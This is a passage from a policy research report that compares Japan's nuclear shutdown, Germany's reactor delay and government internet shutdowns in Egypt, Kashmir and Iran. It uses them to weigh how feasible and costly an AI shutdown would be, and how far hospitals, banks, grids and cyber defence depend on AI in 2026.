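| July 2012 | two running, both at the Ohi plant |
| 15 September 2013 | none running |
| 11 August 2015 | first restart under new safety rules, at the Sendai plant in Kagoshima (not the city of Sendai) |
| November 2026 | 15 restarted, out of 33 that remain |

The 15 reactors have a combined capacity of 14.6 gigawatts, according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association. They don't all run at once. Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection* reported that one reactor at the Genkai plant restarted on 27 October 2026 after four months offline, and that another there was due to shut down in mid-November. In 2025 nuclear power supplied only about 9% of Japan's electricity.

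Japan's return to nuclear power is still uneven. Another plant, Tomari, should restart in 2027. But in September 2026 Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after a scandal over falsified earthquake data, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), a survey by Nippon.com. Two months later TEPCO postponed restarting a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its largest plant, because of a construction problem, according to Paraskova's *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (2026).

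### How the reactors stopped

Japanese reactors had to stop roughly every 13 months for a routine inspection, and after the 2011 accident the operators could not get permission to restart them. The fleet therefore shut down gradually, without a single order to close it. The government did press Chubu Electric to stop its Hamaoka plant in May 2011, because a large earthquake seemed likely there. When only 19 reactors were still running, the newspaper Nikkei pointed out that the inspection timetable alone could close them all by spring 2012 (Energia.gr's *Japan Power Bills Could Rise 18% Without Nuclear Power*).

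To restart a reactor, a company needed the consent of the local town and prefecture. This requirement came more from custom and local agreements than from law, but companies and ministers respected it. From July 2013, the company also had to convince a new regulator that the reactor met much stricter safety rules.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took almost 14 years to restart after it stopped for an inspection in March 2012. The regulator approved its safety upgrades in December 2017, and the prefecture's governor consented to the restart in November 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*. Between those dates, the regulator barred TEPCO from running the plant for more than two years over security failings. The reactor restarted in January 2026.

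It was therefore easier to keep a reactor off than to restart it. Shinzo Abe's government, which took office in December 2012, favoured nuclear power, yet for almost two years of its term Japan generated none. The pressure that the dependence argument predicts existed, but the government could not end the shutdown alone, because a governor or the regulator could also refuse.

The gradual closure makes the case less like an AI shutdown in one way. Japan decided on the closures one reactor at a time, so nobody had to announce in March 2011 that the country would do without 30% of its electricity, and power companies had months to prepare for each loss.

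### What filled the gap

Gas, oil and coal supplied most of the replacement power. Their share of Japan's electricity rose from about 62% in fiscal 2010, which ended in March 2011, to about 88% in fiscal 2013, according to government figures reported by JAIF. Coal plants were already running at nearly full capacity, so the increase came mainly from imported oil and liquefied natural gas.

The power companies had this capacity because an electricity system needs enough plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year. On most other days, some plants stand idle or run below full power. For the summer of 2012, officials expected 11.8 gigawatts less nuclear power than a year earlier and a net 10.7 gigawatts more from all other sources. Reopening plants that had been shut for years added only about 1 gigawatt, and emergency generators added 2.3.

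Companies also got more out of their plants by putting off maintenance. Kansai Electric, which serves Osaka and Kyoto, planned to run every conventional plant it owned in the summer of 2012 (Kansai Electric 2012). It postponed major repairs and used a special rule, introduced after the earthquake, to run some plants past their legal inspection dates. Companies can do this for a summer or two, but they eventually have to make the repairs.

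Japan was lucky that spare gas was available when its reactors shut down. Qatar had expanded its gas exports in the hope of selling to the United States, which then found plenty of its own gas in shale. The Japanese economy ministry's *FY 2014 Annual Report on Energy (Energy White Paper 2015) Outline* (2015) says this helped Japan meet its sudden extra demand.

People also used less electricity. In the Tokyo area, where the earthquake had damaged conventional power stations too, the government set a target of a 15% cut for the summer of 2011. Peak demand fell from 60.0 to 49.2 gigawatts, or 18%, according to TEPCO's *The trend of daily peak demand* (2011). Cooler weather explains a little of this, but on equally hot days demand was 9 to 10 gigawatts lower than the year before. The law required large firms to cut their use, while households were only asked to, and most did. In Tokyo and the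 north-east, the average air-conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C.

A recovery curve for Japan's electricity supply would stay close to 100% for most of this period, but it would not show what people gave up to save power, such as a pensioner turning off the air conditioner.

### Why Ohi restarted in 2012

The first major threat to the shutdown was a forecast power shortage in Kansai, which nearly ended it. The region had relied on nuclear power more than most, and in spring 2012 the government forecast that it would be about 15% short of electricity if the summer was as hot as in 2010. Nuclear Engineering International reported that restarting reactors 3 and 4 at Ohi would cut the shortage to less than 1%.

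The prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, used the dependence argument to call for a restart on 8 June 2012 (*Press Conference by Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda (2012)*). He said that blackouts would endanger lives and jobs, and that importing more fuel would raise prices and leave Japan more exposed to trouble in the Middle East. If the country's nuclear plants stayed off, he said, "Japanese society will not be able to function".

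The town and the prefecture agreed to the restart Noda had sought, and the government gave permission on 16 June, according to World Nuclear News' *Ohi reactors cleared for restart*. Both reactors were at full power by 26 July.

ISEP (2012), a Tokyo think tank that promotes renewable energy, had disputed the forecast in April, arguing that Kansai would have a surplus of nearly 6% without any reactors. It accused the government of assuming that people would use as much electricity as they had before the accident. An earlier official estimate had put the shortage at 18.4%, but by the government's own figures it would fall to 5.5% if demand stayed at the 2011 level.

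After the summer, a team working for the Union of Kansai Governments (2012), an association of the region's prefectures and cities, reviewed the region's electricity supply and demand. Demand peaked at 26.8 gigawatts, below the forecast of 29.9. The team estimated that people had saved about 3 gigawatts on average, more than the 2.4 that Ohi supplied. It then calculated how close the region would have come to a blackout without the two reactors on each of 46 summer weekdays.

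| Peak demand as a share of supply | What happened | No Ohi, same saving | No Ohi, saving only as in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 90% | 42 days | 17 days | 3 days |
| 90% to 97% | 4 days | 28 days | 15 days |
| Over 97%, up to 100% (emergency appeals) | 0 days | 1 day | 17 days |
| Over 100% (planned blackouts) | 0 days | 0 days | 11 days |

So Kansai could have managed without Ohi, but only just, and with some luck. Rain had filled the hydroelectric reservoirs, no large power station broke down, and the weather was milder than in 2010. People might also have saved less electricity if the authorities hadn't warned them of blackouts. The team wondered whether some households had pushed themselves too hard.

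Officials in June could not have known any of this, so the restart may still have been a reasonable precaution. Noda's larger claim is much harder to defend. Only the two Ohi reactors were running during the record heat of summer 2013, and Japan Today's *Utilities perform high wire balancing act to avoid shortages* reported that the country had got through it without a blackout. That September, the Ohi reactors shut down for inspection too. Japan then went 23 months without nuclear power, including all of summer 2014, and society kept functioning.

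Ohi had an exemption, in the sense used for Ukraine's power cuts. It covered two of Japan's roughly 50 reactors and ended at the next inspection because nobody renewed it. Noda had wanted more, and told the press conference that running the reactors only for the summer would not be enough.

### The cost in money and emissions

The extra fuel cost 2.3 trillion yen in fiscal 2011, 3.1 trillion in 2012 and 3.6 trillion in 2013, according to government figures that JAIF reported. The 2013 figure is about 28,000 yen, or $240, per person in the country. The cost was roughly what people had been told to expect. While 19 reactors were still running, a research institute had forecast 3.47 trillion yen for 2012.

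Between fiscal 2010 and 2014, the price of electricity rose by 25% for households and 38% for industry (METI's *Japan's Energy Situation*). The average household's bill rose less, by 13.7% between 2010 and 2013, partly because people used less power. Small firms complained that they couldn't pass the increase on to their customers.

The closures were only one reason for these increases. Eurasia Review's *Japan Energy Profile* notes that the yen lost value during the same period and that oil was expensive until mid-2014. Both would have made Japan's imported fuel more expensive even if every reactor had kept running, though the country would then have needed less of it.

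Japan's greenhouse gas emissions rose 4%, from 1,286 million tonnes in fiscal 2010 to 1,337 million in fiscal 2011 (METI (2015)). They reached about 1,400 million in fiscal 2013, roughly their 2007 level, before the financial crisis. Gas-fired generation has fallen every year since 2017 as reactors have restarted and solar power has grown, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

### Did the closures kill people?

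Two teams of economists have tried to estimate how many people died because electricity became more expensive or scarcer. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect of higher prices. Prices rose more in regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power, so the economists could compare how deaths varied with temperature at low and high prices. Higher prices led people to use less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather. The economists estimate that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold about 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the national total would be roughly 4,600.

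Researchers concluded that stopping nuclear power had killed more people than the accident did. That comparison doesn't settle whether the closures were a mistake, because they were meant to prevent another accident. A fair test would weigh the deaths against the chance and likely toll of a second accident, which nobody knows. The estimate also attributes to the closures some price rises that a weak yen and expensive oil would have caused anyway, but it leaves out any illness caused by burning more fossil fuel.

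The study found no increase in deaths from heat, which is surprising because people in Japan had cut back on air conditioning for several summers. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) offer an explanation. They calculate that higher prices account for only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, and appeals, advice and social pressure for most of the rest, so a study of prices alone would miss much of the effect.

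He and Tanaka instead compared regions with different official saving targets, which ranged from zero in Okinawa to 15% in Tokyo. In regions with higher targets, extreme temperatures killed more people than before, especially in summer. They estimate that the saving campaigns led to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year. The main reason appears to be that people used less air conditioning, as the government had asked.

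This estimate has its own weaknesses. Japan had only ten electricity regions, and those with high targets also differed from the others in other ways. The estimate overlaps with the price study, so adding the two totals could count some deaths twice. But the deaths are plausible, and they would have been hard to notice at the time because people would not usually connect an old man's death in a hot flat with energy policy.

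Even the larger figure comes to about 6 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Puerto Rico's official toll after Hurricane Maria was about 90 per 100,000 in under six months, although the storm itself caused some of those deaths. The Japanese government could probably have prevented some deaths by asking offices and factories to save more electricity and telling older people to keep their air conditioning on.

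### Germany's short delay

Germany closed its reactors on a timetable set by law. It shut eight soon after the Fukushima accident and set the end of 2022 as the deadline for the last ones. By then three were left, supplying about 6% of the country's electricity. The German government feared a shortage that winter because Russia had cut its gas deliveries after invading Ukraine and many French reactors were out of service. In October 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered that all three could run until 15 April 2023, and they closed on that date.

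In Germany, as in Kansai, fear of a single difficult season was enough to relax the closure. The German exemption delayed it by three and a half months. A longer extension would have required a new law, because the exemption had a set end date, and new fuel, because the operators had only what was already in their reactors. Germany was also responding to an accident in another country, which suggests that a disaster abroad can persuade people to give something up.

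### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Japan could close its reactors because other power stations, such as gas plants, could supply the same electricity through the same wires, and customers didn't have to learn anything new. An older AI model or a competitor's might replace a withdrawn one almost as smoothly, as the Pentagon hoped when it set out to replace Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Replacing AI with people would be harder, because few employers keep extra clerks who could take over the work, whereas power companies have spare plants to meet peaks in demand.

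AI has no good equivalent to imported fuel either. Japan could buy gas from Qatar without bringing back the risk of a meltdown in Fukui. A country that turned off its own AI systems and bought the same service from abroad might keep much of the danger, if the model could do harm across borders. Relying on imported fuel also left Japan exposed, as Noda had warned. In March 2026, during a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, The Asia Business Daily's *Japan to Raise Electricity Rates Amid Rising Oil Prices* reported fears that fuel prices would climb, just as household bills were rising because a winter subsidy had ended.

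The Fukushima accident was shown on television and forced people from their homes. An AI disaster might be just as visible, but many of those who want to be able to stop AI hope to do it before a disaster, because of test results or a narrow escape. Japan offers little evidence that the public would accept years of higher bills for such an early shutdown. Before 2011, people had warned about the danger tsunamis posed to reactors, but the reactors kept running.

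The default might be the easiest of Japan's conditions to copy. A reactor has to stop from time to time, and each stop gave its opponents a chance to keep it off, but an AI model runs until someone decides to end it. Lawmakers could change that by requiring licences that expire, so that a company would have to show, perhaps every year, that its model was safe enough to keep running. A default of this kind would suit a pause particularly well, because someone already has to decide to release each new model.

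Japan's shutdown is much less useful as a precedent for shutting down AI in an emergency, because Japan took 14 months to reach zero running reactors, and its power companies used the time to buy fuel and get old fossil-fuel plants running. The years off also made nuclear power harder to bring back. By the time Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restarted, about 60% of the staff due to operate its two newest reactors had never run one, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An AI shutdown would not become harder to reverse over time in the same way, since a stored model is quick to restart.

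## Internet shutdowns ordered by governments

Japan took 14 months to stop its last reactor, but some governments have cut millions of people off from the internet in a single evening. Like AI, the internet is a general-purpose technology that banks, shops and hospitals build into their daily work. The authorities who cut it could have restored it at any moment, so the length of each shutdown was largely their choice. However, their motive was political control, and the people who suffered from the shutdowns had no say in them.

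| Shutdown | Began | How complete | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 28 January 2011 | about 94% of routes gone | five and a half days |
| Jammu and Kashmir | 4 August 2019 | internet, mobile calls and landlines all off | more than five months before the Kashmir Valley got any mobile internet |
| Iran | 13 June 2025 | international traffic down about 90% | 12 days, of which two and a half were near-total |
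| Iran | 8 January 2026 | traffic near zero | between two and three weeks |
| Iran | 28 February 2026 | traffic well under 1% of normal | 88 days |

### Egypt: a few phone calls

On the evening of 27 January 2011, two days after mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began, the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2011) reconstructed the cut from public records of routes. A route is a network operator's announcement that it can deliver data to a certain set of addresses. If the operator withdraws it, the rest of the internet cannot send data there. Egypt had 2,928 visible routes that evening. Soon after midnight about 2,500 disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 1:30 a.m. only 176 were left.

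Five large providers in Egypt closed their connections one after another, about three minutes apart on average, which suggested to Scientific American that each had received a phone call. A few calls would have been enough because only a few companies carried the country's international traffic. Most of the undersea cables also led to a single exchange building, the main connection point for the state-controlled telephone company.

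One provider stayed online at first. Its customers included the stock exchange, the National Bank of Egypt and the Commercial International Bank, so observers suspected the government had deliberately exempted it. But on the evening of 31 January, all 83 of its routes disappeared almost simultaneously. Eubanks (2011), in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, a message to other network engineers, identified the provider as Noor and noted that the stock exchange's website was also offline. If the government had exempted Noor to protect the banks' connection, the exemption lasted less than four days.

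Service returned on 2 February in no obvious order of priority. The main providers all reconnected at about the same time. Nothing had needed repair, and more than 2,500 routes were back within half an hour.

The shutdown failed to stop the protests, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Dainotti and colleagues think the shutdown may even have brought more people onto the streets. They do not establish why the government restored the internet when it did.

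### Kashmir: a list of approved websites

India's government cut off communications in Jammu and Kashmir, then the country's only Muslim-majority state, on the eve of revoking its constitutional autonomy. *Kashmir's Communication Shutdown* (2020), a timeline by the International Federation of Journalists, records that landlines and mobile phones stopped working along with the internet, and that the authorities arrested three former chief ministers. The next day the post office stopped taking parcels. Indian law lets officials order telephone companies to suspend service, so the government did not need to own every company. The evidence of how complete the shutdown was comes from official orders and news reports, not from network measurements like those for Egypt.

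Officials restored service in small steps, some of which overlapped:

1. On 27 December 2019 they partly lifted the shutdown in Kargil, a remote district (Global Voices (2020)).
2. On 1 January 2020 they restored text messages, according to Scroll.in's *Kashmir* (2020).
3. Earlier in January than the general reopening, some hospitals reportedly got their internet back (DW's *India grants limited internet access for Kashmir*).
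4. In the week before 25 January they ordered the return of prepaid mobile phones in the Kashmir Valley, and of slow mobile internet in the Jammu area, Business Standard reported.
5. On 25 January they allowed slow mobile internet in the Valley, but only for 301 approved websites.

The approved list originally had 153 sites. The longer version covered email, banking, education, jobs, travel, sport and entertainment, and included 53 news sites and 13 sites for government and other services, but no social media. Even this limited access was cut off again within hours, and the administration kept renewing the restrictions every few days, saying they prevented terrorism.

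Ukraine's exemptions from power cuts protect particular users, such as a hospital, whereas Kashmir's list exempted particular services, so anyone with a working phone could in principle reach a bank online. Exempting services avoids having to judge each applicant, but the list is hard to get right because a web page often loads parts of itself from other companies' servers and may not work if the list omits them.

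India's Supreme Court had some influence on the reopening. On 10 January 2020 it ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely, and told officials to consider restoring access for hospitals, online banking and other essential services. The approved list for the Valley followed two weeks later. But high-speed mobile internet did not return until February 2021, a year and a half after the shutdown began.

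### Iran: a domestic network as fallback

Iran was much better prepared than Egypt for a long shutdown. Nearly all of its international traffic passes through gateways run by the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. The country also has a National Information Network, which can keep Iranian websites and services working when foreign connections are off.

In June 2025, during a 12-day war with Israel, Iran's government restricted internet access, saying it was doing so to deter cyberattacks. The Internet Society recorded a near-total shutdown from 18 to 21 June, with service apparently fully restored by 25 June. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) puts the fall in international traffic at about 90%.

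The next shutdown came during nationwide protests over the collapse of the currency. On the evening of 8 January 2026, traffic took a little over two hours to fall almost to nothing. These measurements suggest a slower process than the automated, almost instant "kill switch" that the director of the monitoring group NetBlocks described to Euronews (2026). At first the authorities also cut off the domestic network, landlines and even the special SIM cards of privileged users. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that security forces massacred thousands of protesters and bystanders within two days.

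Accounts differ on how long this shutdown lasted because traffic came back briefly several times before returning more fully on about 27 January. Even then, traffic was only about a quarter of its earlier level. Users could reach a limited set of foreign services, including search engines, email, maps, app stores and ChatGPT.

The longest cut began on 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli air strikes. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic fall to well under 1% of its previous level, and it stayed very low until 26 May. Iran's method differed from Egypt's. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the routes stayed in place while the state gateway discarded the data. Some state and mobile-network equipment remained reachable from abroad, but very little of what ordinary people used did.

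Most Iranians fell back on the domestic network, which still handled shopping, ride-hailing and education, according to Dawn's *Internet partially restored in Iran after months-long shutdown* (2026). But analysts cited in Arab News' *Iran declares Starlink ‘legitimate target’ as internet blackout enters second month* said the network had degraded as the war went on, which limited communication between essential services.

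Some people kept their foreign connections. For *The price of access* (2026), Payande interviewed ten business owners, technicians and other users in Iran. In the first week or two, fairly open access seemed to be limited mainly to journalists and people with ties to institutions. Later, telephone companies sold "Pro Internet" SIM cards to companies and researchers who passed a screening. Other businesses got access for a limited time at a fixed location, often through a chamber of commerce. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found that military-focused channels and government supporters were active online during the wartime cut. Many exemptions therefore depended on connections or political usefulness, and a hospital's supplier might have been less likely to get one than a pro-government commentator. Other users found their own ways around the cut.

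### Who turned Iran's internet back on

A government spokeswoman quoted by the Daily Herald said the Supreme National Security Council had ordered the tiered system. But by late April, the first vice president was saying that the government opposed tiered access, and the communications ministry was saying that the restrictions came from elsewhere. NIAC, an Iranian American organisation, noted that the internet was still down 20 days after a ceasefire and that no single authority had taken responsibility. The Daily Herald reported that the security services were overruling the civilian government.

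President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the reopening on 25 May, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran partially restores internet after 88-day blackout* (2026). The next day the judiciary suspended the new presidential body that had ordered it, but connections began to return anyway. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that negotiators were by then close to a more lasting truce. Economic pressure and the fading wartime danger probably both helped end the shutdown, though it is hard to say which mattered more.

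After an 88-day shutdown, Iran restored home broadband first, while mobile internet was still off (Nukta, *Iran partially restores internet access after 88-day shutdown*, 2026). On the first day, nearly 92% of the web requests Cloudflare received from Iran came from Tehran.

Several measurements made the recovery look better than it was. Two days after the reopening, NetBlocks put devices' ability to connect at 86% of normal, but the analysis firm Kentik put traffic at about 40%. Filterwatch (2026), a group that monitors Iranian censorship, concluded that the authorities had reopened the gateways but kept their capacity very low. Internet-wide scans exaggerated the recovery even more. They eventually found 3.6 times as many Iranian computers as before the year's first shutdown, because equipment at the gateway was sending fake replies for computers that did not exist.

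In June an official at the communications ministry announced that Iran would not shut the internet down again, even in a crisis (Washington Examiner, *Iranian communications official says country will no longer have internet blackouts*, 2026). But in September a deputy minister in the same ministry said that if satellite internet became widespread, the state would be unable to cut the internet and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, suspected that he mainly wanted to discourage people from buying satellite terminals. Even so, his remark shows that the earlier shutdowns depended on traffic passing through a small number of companies the state could command.

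### Counting the cost

A simple way to estimate the cost of a shutdown is to multiply a country's daily output by the share that depends on the internet and by the length of the cut:

$$C = \frac{Y}{365} \times s \times D$$

Here Y is yearly output, s is the share that stops without the internet, and D is the number of days. Suppose a country produces $365 billion a year and loses the internet for 88 days. The cost is $4.4 billion if s is 5%, and $8.8 billion if s is 10%. Nobody can measure s precisely, so the result depends heavily on a guess. The formula also counts postponed purchases as losses and leaves out lasting damage, such as customers who never return.

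Another approach is to ask businesses what they lost. They know their own accounts, but they have a reason to give a high figure, and they may not be able to separate losses caused by the shutdown from those caused by other events at the time.

The estimates for Kashmir are hard to reconcile. The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industries estimated that businesses lost around $2 billion between 5 August and 3 December 2019, but Inc42's *J&K Allowed 2G Services While Rest Of India Awaits 5G* puts the loss from internet shutdowns in all of India that year at $1.3 billion. Kashmir was also under a wider security lockdown during those four months, so the Chamber's total may include sales that shops would have lost even with a working connection.

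Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the damage at $80 million a day, or about $7 billion over 88 days. That is roughly 89 cents per person per day, about a third more than Japan paid for extra fuel in 2013, and Iran is a much poorer country. Payande's estimate is far lower, at hundreds of trillions of rials a month. That is less than $500 million a month at the autumn exchange rate of about 2.2 million rials to the dollar, compared with $2.4 billion on the Chamber's figure. Air strikes were also damaging the economy, and neither estimate clearly separates their effect from that of the shutdown.

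Shutdowns visibly harm small businesses, but the total harm is harder to calculate. Young Iranians who worked online lost their incomes, and employers in software, marketing and finance began laying people off. Dovhaniuk reports in *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* that many companies lost their main way of communicating. In Kashmir, the shutdown disrupted bank payments, tax returns and college admissions. The government set up internet kiosks, and people travelled to them and queued.

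There is much less evidence about hospitals. Some in Kashmir apparently waited about five months for an internet connection, and while the telephones were off, families without a working line could not have called an ambulance. The number of patients who suffered as a result is unknown. A low count of recorded deaths would not be reassuring, because a communications blackout also makes deaths harder to report.

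### What the shutdowns imply for AI

Iran's rulers kept the country cut off from the global internet for 88 days, even though some of their officials agreed that the country depended on it. In January, a former head of the country's cyberspace centre compared losing the internet to losing water, electricity and gas (IntelliNews' *Iran's former cyber chief says internet shutdown tool will soon be beyond government control*). *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* reports that a deputy minister called long shutdowns a threat to national security in May.

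Iran gave up most of its foreign connections but kept a domestic substitute for much of what people needed each day. Kashmir lost more, but it is one region, and the officials who ordered the cut still had working networks elsewhere in the country. Neither case shows that a government could do without computer networks entirely.

Governments could probably shut down the most capable AI models as quickly as they have cut internet access, where a few companies run those models in a few large data centres. An order to those companies would work much like the calls to Egypt's providers. It would not reach models that people had already downloaded to their own machines, just as Iran's gateway cannot block a satellite link. A country also could not directly command a company that ran its models abroad, although it could try to block access to them. Some people have proposed cutting networks to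 stop an AI system, which would add the harms of an internet shutdown to those of losing AI.

The comparison with an AI shutdown is weakest on public consent. Iran's government was willing to use lethal force against people who objected, and Mubarak lost power two weeks after Egypt's shutdown began. A government that had to win elections might find an 88-day shutdown much harder to sustain, though it could also offer the public a better reason and pay for some of the losses.

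The same history is a reason to be careful about giving anyone the power to shut down AI. A government could cite a danger from AI to silence its opponents, or exempt its supporters as Iran did. The Indian court's ruling suggests some safeguards. A law could require every shutdown order to be public, expire on a fixed date and be reviewed regularly. It could also require access for hospitals and banks to be settled at the start instead of five months later.

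## How far critical services rely on AI in 2026

The dependence argument starts from the prediction that critical services will come to depend on AI. By late 2026 there is enough evidence to check how far that has happened. AI is a convenience if a service would be much the same without it. It is a productivity tool if the service would continue, but with more work, delays or mistakes. It is a condition of service if the service would stop or become unsafe and nothing could replace the AI in time. The dependence argument holds only if AI is a condition of service.

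The effect of a shutdown also depends on which AI it would remove. Power companies have long used machine learning to forecast demand, and banks use it to spot suspicious payments. These are narrow programs, each trained for one job. Most shutdown proposals target large general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, program and carry out long tasks. Even if a bank cannot do without its fraud filter, that is an obstacle to switching off a general model only if the filter runs on one.

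Most surveys count how many organisations use AI, which is a poor guide to how much they need it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A firm that produces no more with AI than it did before should be able to manage without it, unless its staff no longer know how to do the work themselves. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, have spread since the survey, so executives might answer differently now.

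### Hospitals

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient record systems, up from 66% a year earlier. The figure comes from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a government analysis of answers from 2,080 hospitals. Predictive AI is an older kind of machine learning that gives each patient or appointment a score. About nine in ten of the hospitals that used it did so to predict how sick their inpatients might become, 67% used it for scheduling and 61% for billing. A doctor or nurse decides what to do about a patient's score. If the scores stopped, staff would have to rely on their own checks to notice which patients were getting worse, and clerks would have more work.

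Among hospitals that belonged to a larger group, 86% had predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Most independent hospitals were therefore treating patients without it, which shows that a hospital can function without it. A large hospital might still struggle to drop it overnight, because its staffing and routines may depend on its scores.

General models arrived later. TechTarget's *Survey* reported that 31.5% of 2,174 American hospitals were early adopters of generative AI (which produces text and other material) in their record systems in 2024. Individual doctors have adopted AI faster. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of the 1,692 doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association in early 2026 used some form of AI at work, more than double the share three years before. Many use it to review medical literature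 and make clinical decisions, according to *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026).

Estimates of AI use in health care depend heavily on who is surveyed. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which draws on US Census Bureau surveys, puts the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI in autumn 2026 at only 27.6%. That count includes many small practices and care providers, and it may miss doctors who use a chatbot their employer never bought.

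If the general models stopped, doctors would have to write their own notes and look up the research themselves. They would still have the patient's history and test results, which Irish doctors lost in 2021. Appointments would take longer, and some doctors would miss things that the AI would have caught. No good figures exist on how many treatments would become impossible, but the number is probably small.

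### Banks and payments

Britain has unusually good data on AI use in finance. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, published a survey of 196 firms and found that 86% used AI. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered detailed questions about AI agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports their answers.

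| What the firms' AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Start and finish tasks with little human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to be using agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. So if every agent stopped tomorrow, most payments would probably still go through, while bank staff fell behind with their other work.

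Fraud filters would be harder to do without. A bank has only a moment to decide whether a card payment looks suspicious, too little time for a person to check it. Without the filter, the bank could fall back on simple rules, such as refusing large payments from unfamiliar places, but it would miss more fraud or turn away more honest customers. A shutdown limited to general models would not affect most of these filters unless banks had rebuilt them on those models.

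General models make up a growing share of banks' AI use. Generative AI accounted for 56% of the systems firms reported in 2026. Two years earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put foundation models, the large general models behind most generative AI, at 17% of uses. The two categories aren't identical and different firms replied, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

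Banks also rely more on outside suppliers. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35% in 2024, and three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms told the regulators that they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, 凤凰网 reported. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that some participants expected firms to find it harder to change AI provider once agents were part of their core processes. That would also make a rollback harder, because a bank that cannot easily switch to another provider's model may also be unable to return to last year's model.

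The government has powers to supervise such suppliers but has been slow to use them. In April 2026 a committee of MPs criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers to the financial system by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Three months later, the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) still described the opportunity as "moving beyond isolated pilots". The government is promoting AI, so it has a reason to stress how much room is left for growth, but the phrase is consistent with the survey, in which agents mostly advise.

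### Power grids and emergency calls

Good figures are lacking on how far power grids and emergency call services rely on AI, so any judgement has to be based mainly on what AI does there.

Grid operators have to predict demand to have enough power stations ready, and machine learning makes those forecasts more accurate. If the software stopped, engineers could start from last week's demand, adjust it for the weather and keep more plants in reserve. For example, if a grid has a peak demand of 30 gigawatts and keeps enough spare capacity to cover its usual forecasting error, a rise in that error from 2% to 4% would increase the reserve it needs from 0.6 to 1.2 gigawatts (the figures are invented). Customers would pay for the extra fuel, but they would still have power unless the grid was already short of capacity.

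When the voltage rose too high in Spain in 2025, protective devices disconnected generators. Such devices generally respond to fixed limits and don't need a general model. But AI can control industrial equipment directly. In 2022 a learning program ran part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, with separate safety systems ready to shut the equipment down. The program was built for that one job, so a ban on general models would not have affected it. A grid operator that gave a general model live control, without engineers who could take over, would find it much harder to cope with losing the model than one that used it to draft reports.

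Emergency call centres can use AI to transcribe and translate calls or to sort urgent ones from routine ones. As long as a person answers the phone, the service can continue without the AI, although a caller who speaks an uncommon language may have to wait for an interpreter. Losing the AI would be dangerous if a centre had let it answer routine calls and cut staff to match, because those calls would then join the same queue as urgent ones, with fewer people to answer them.

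### Software and cyber defence

Coding assistants are among the AI agents that British financial firms use most. But a program that AI has written can run without the AI. If coding models disappeared, payment systems and hospital records would keep working, and new features would arrive more slowly. Problems would start when software broke that no employee had ever properly understood.

Cyber defenders would find it harder to do without AI, because how much they need it depends on what the attackers have. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes serious flaws that AI helped researchers find in autumn 2026 in PHP, a programming language that runs websites worldwide, and in Java, which many large companies use. According to the report, organisations then had to install the fixes before criminals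 could exploit the flaws, and Google said criminals were using AI to study such fixes and work out which weakness each one repaired. In the British survey, 57% of financial firms rated the current risk of large-scale exploitation of AI-related cyber threats as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be so within one to three years.

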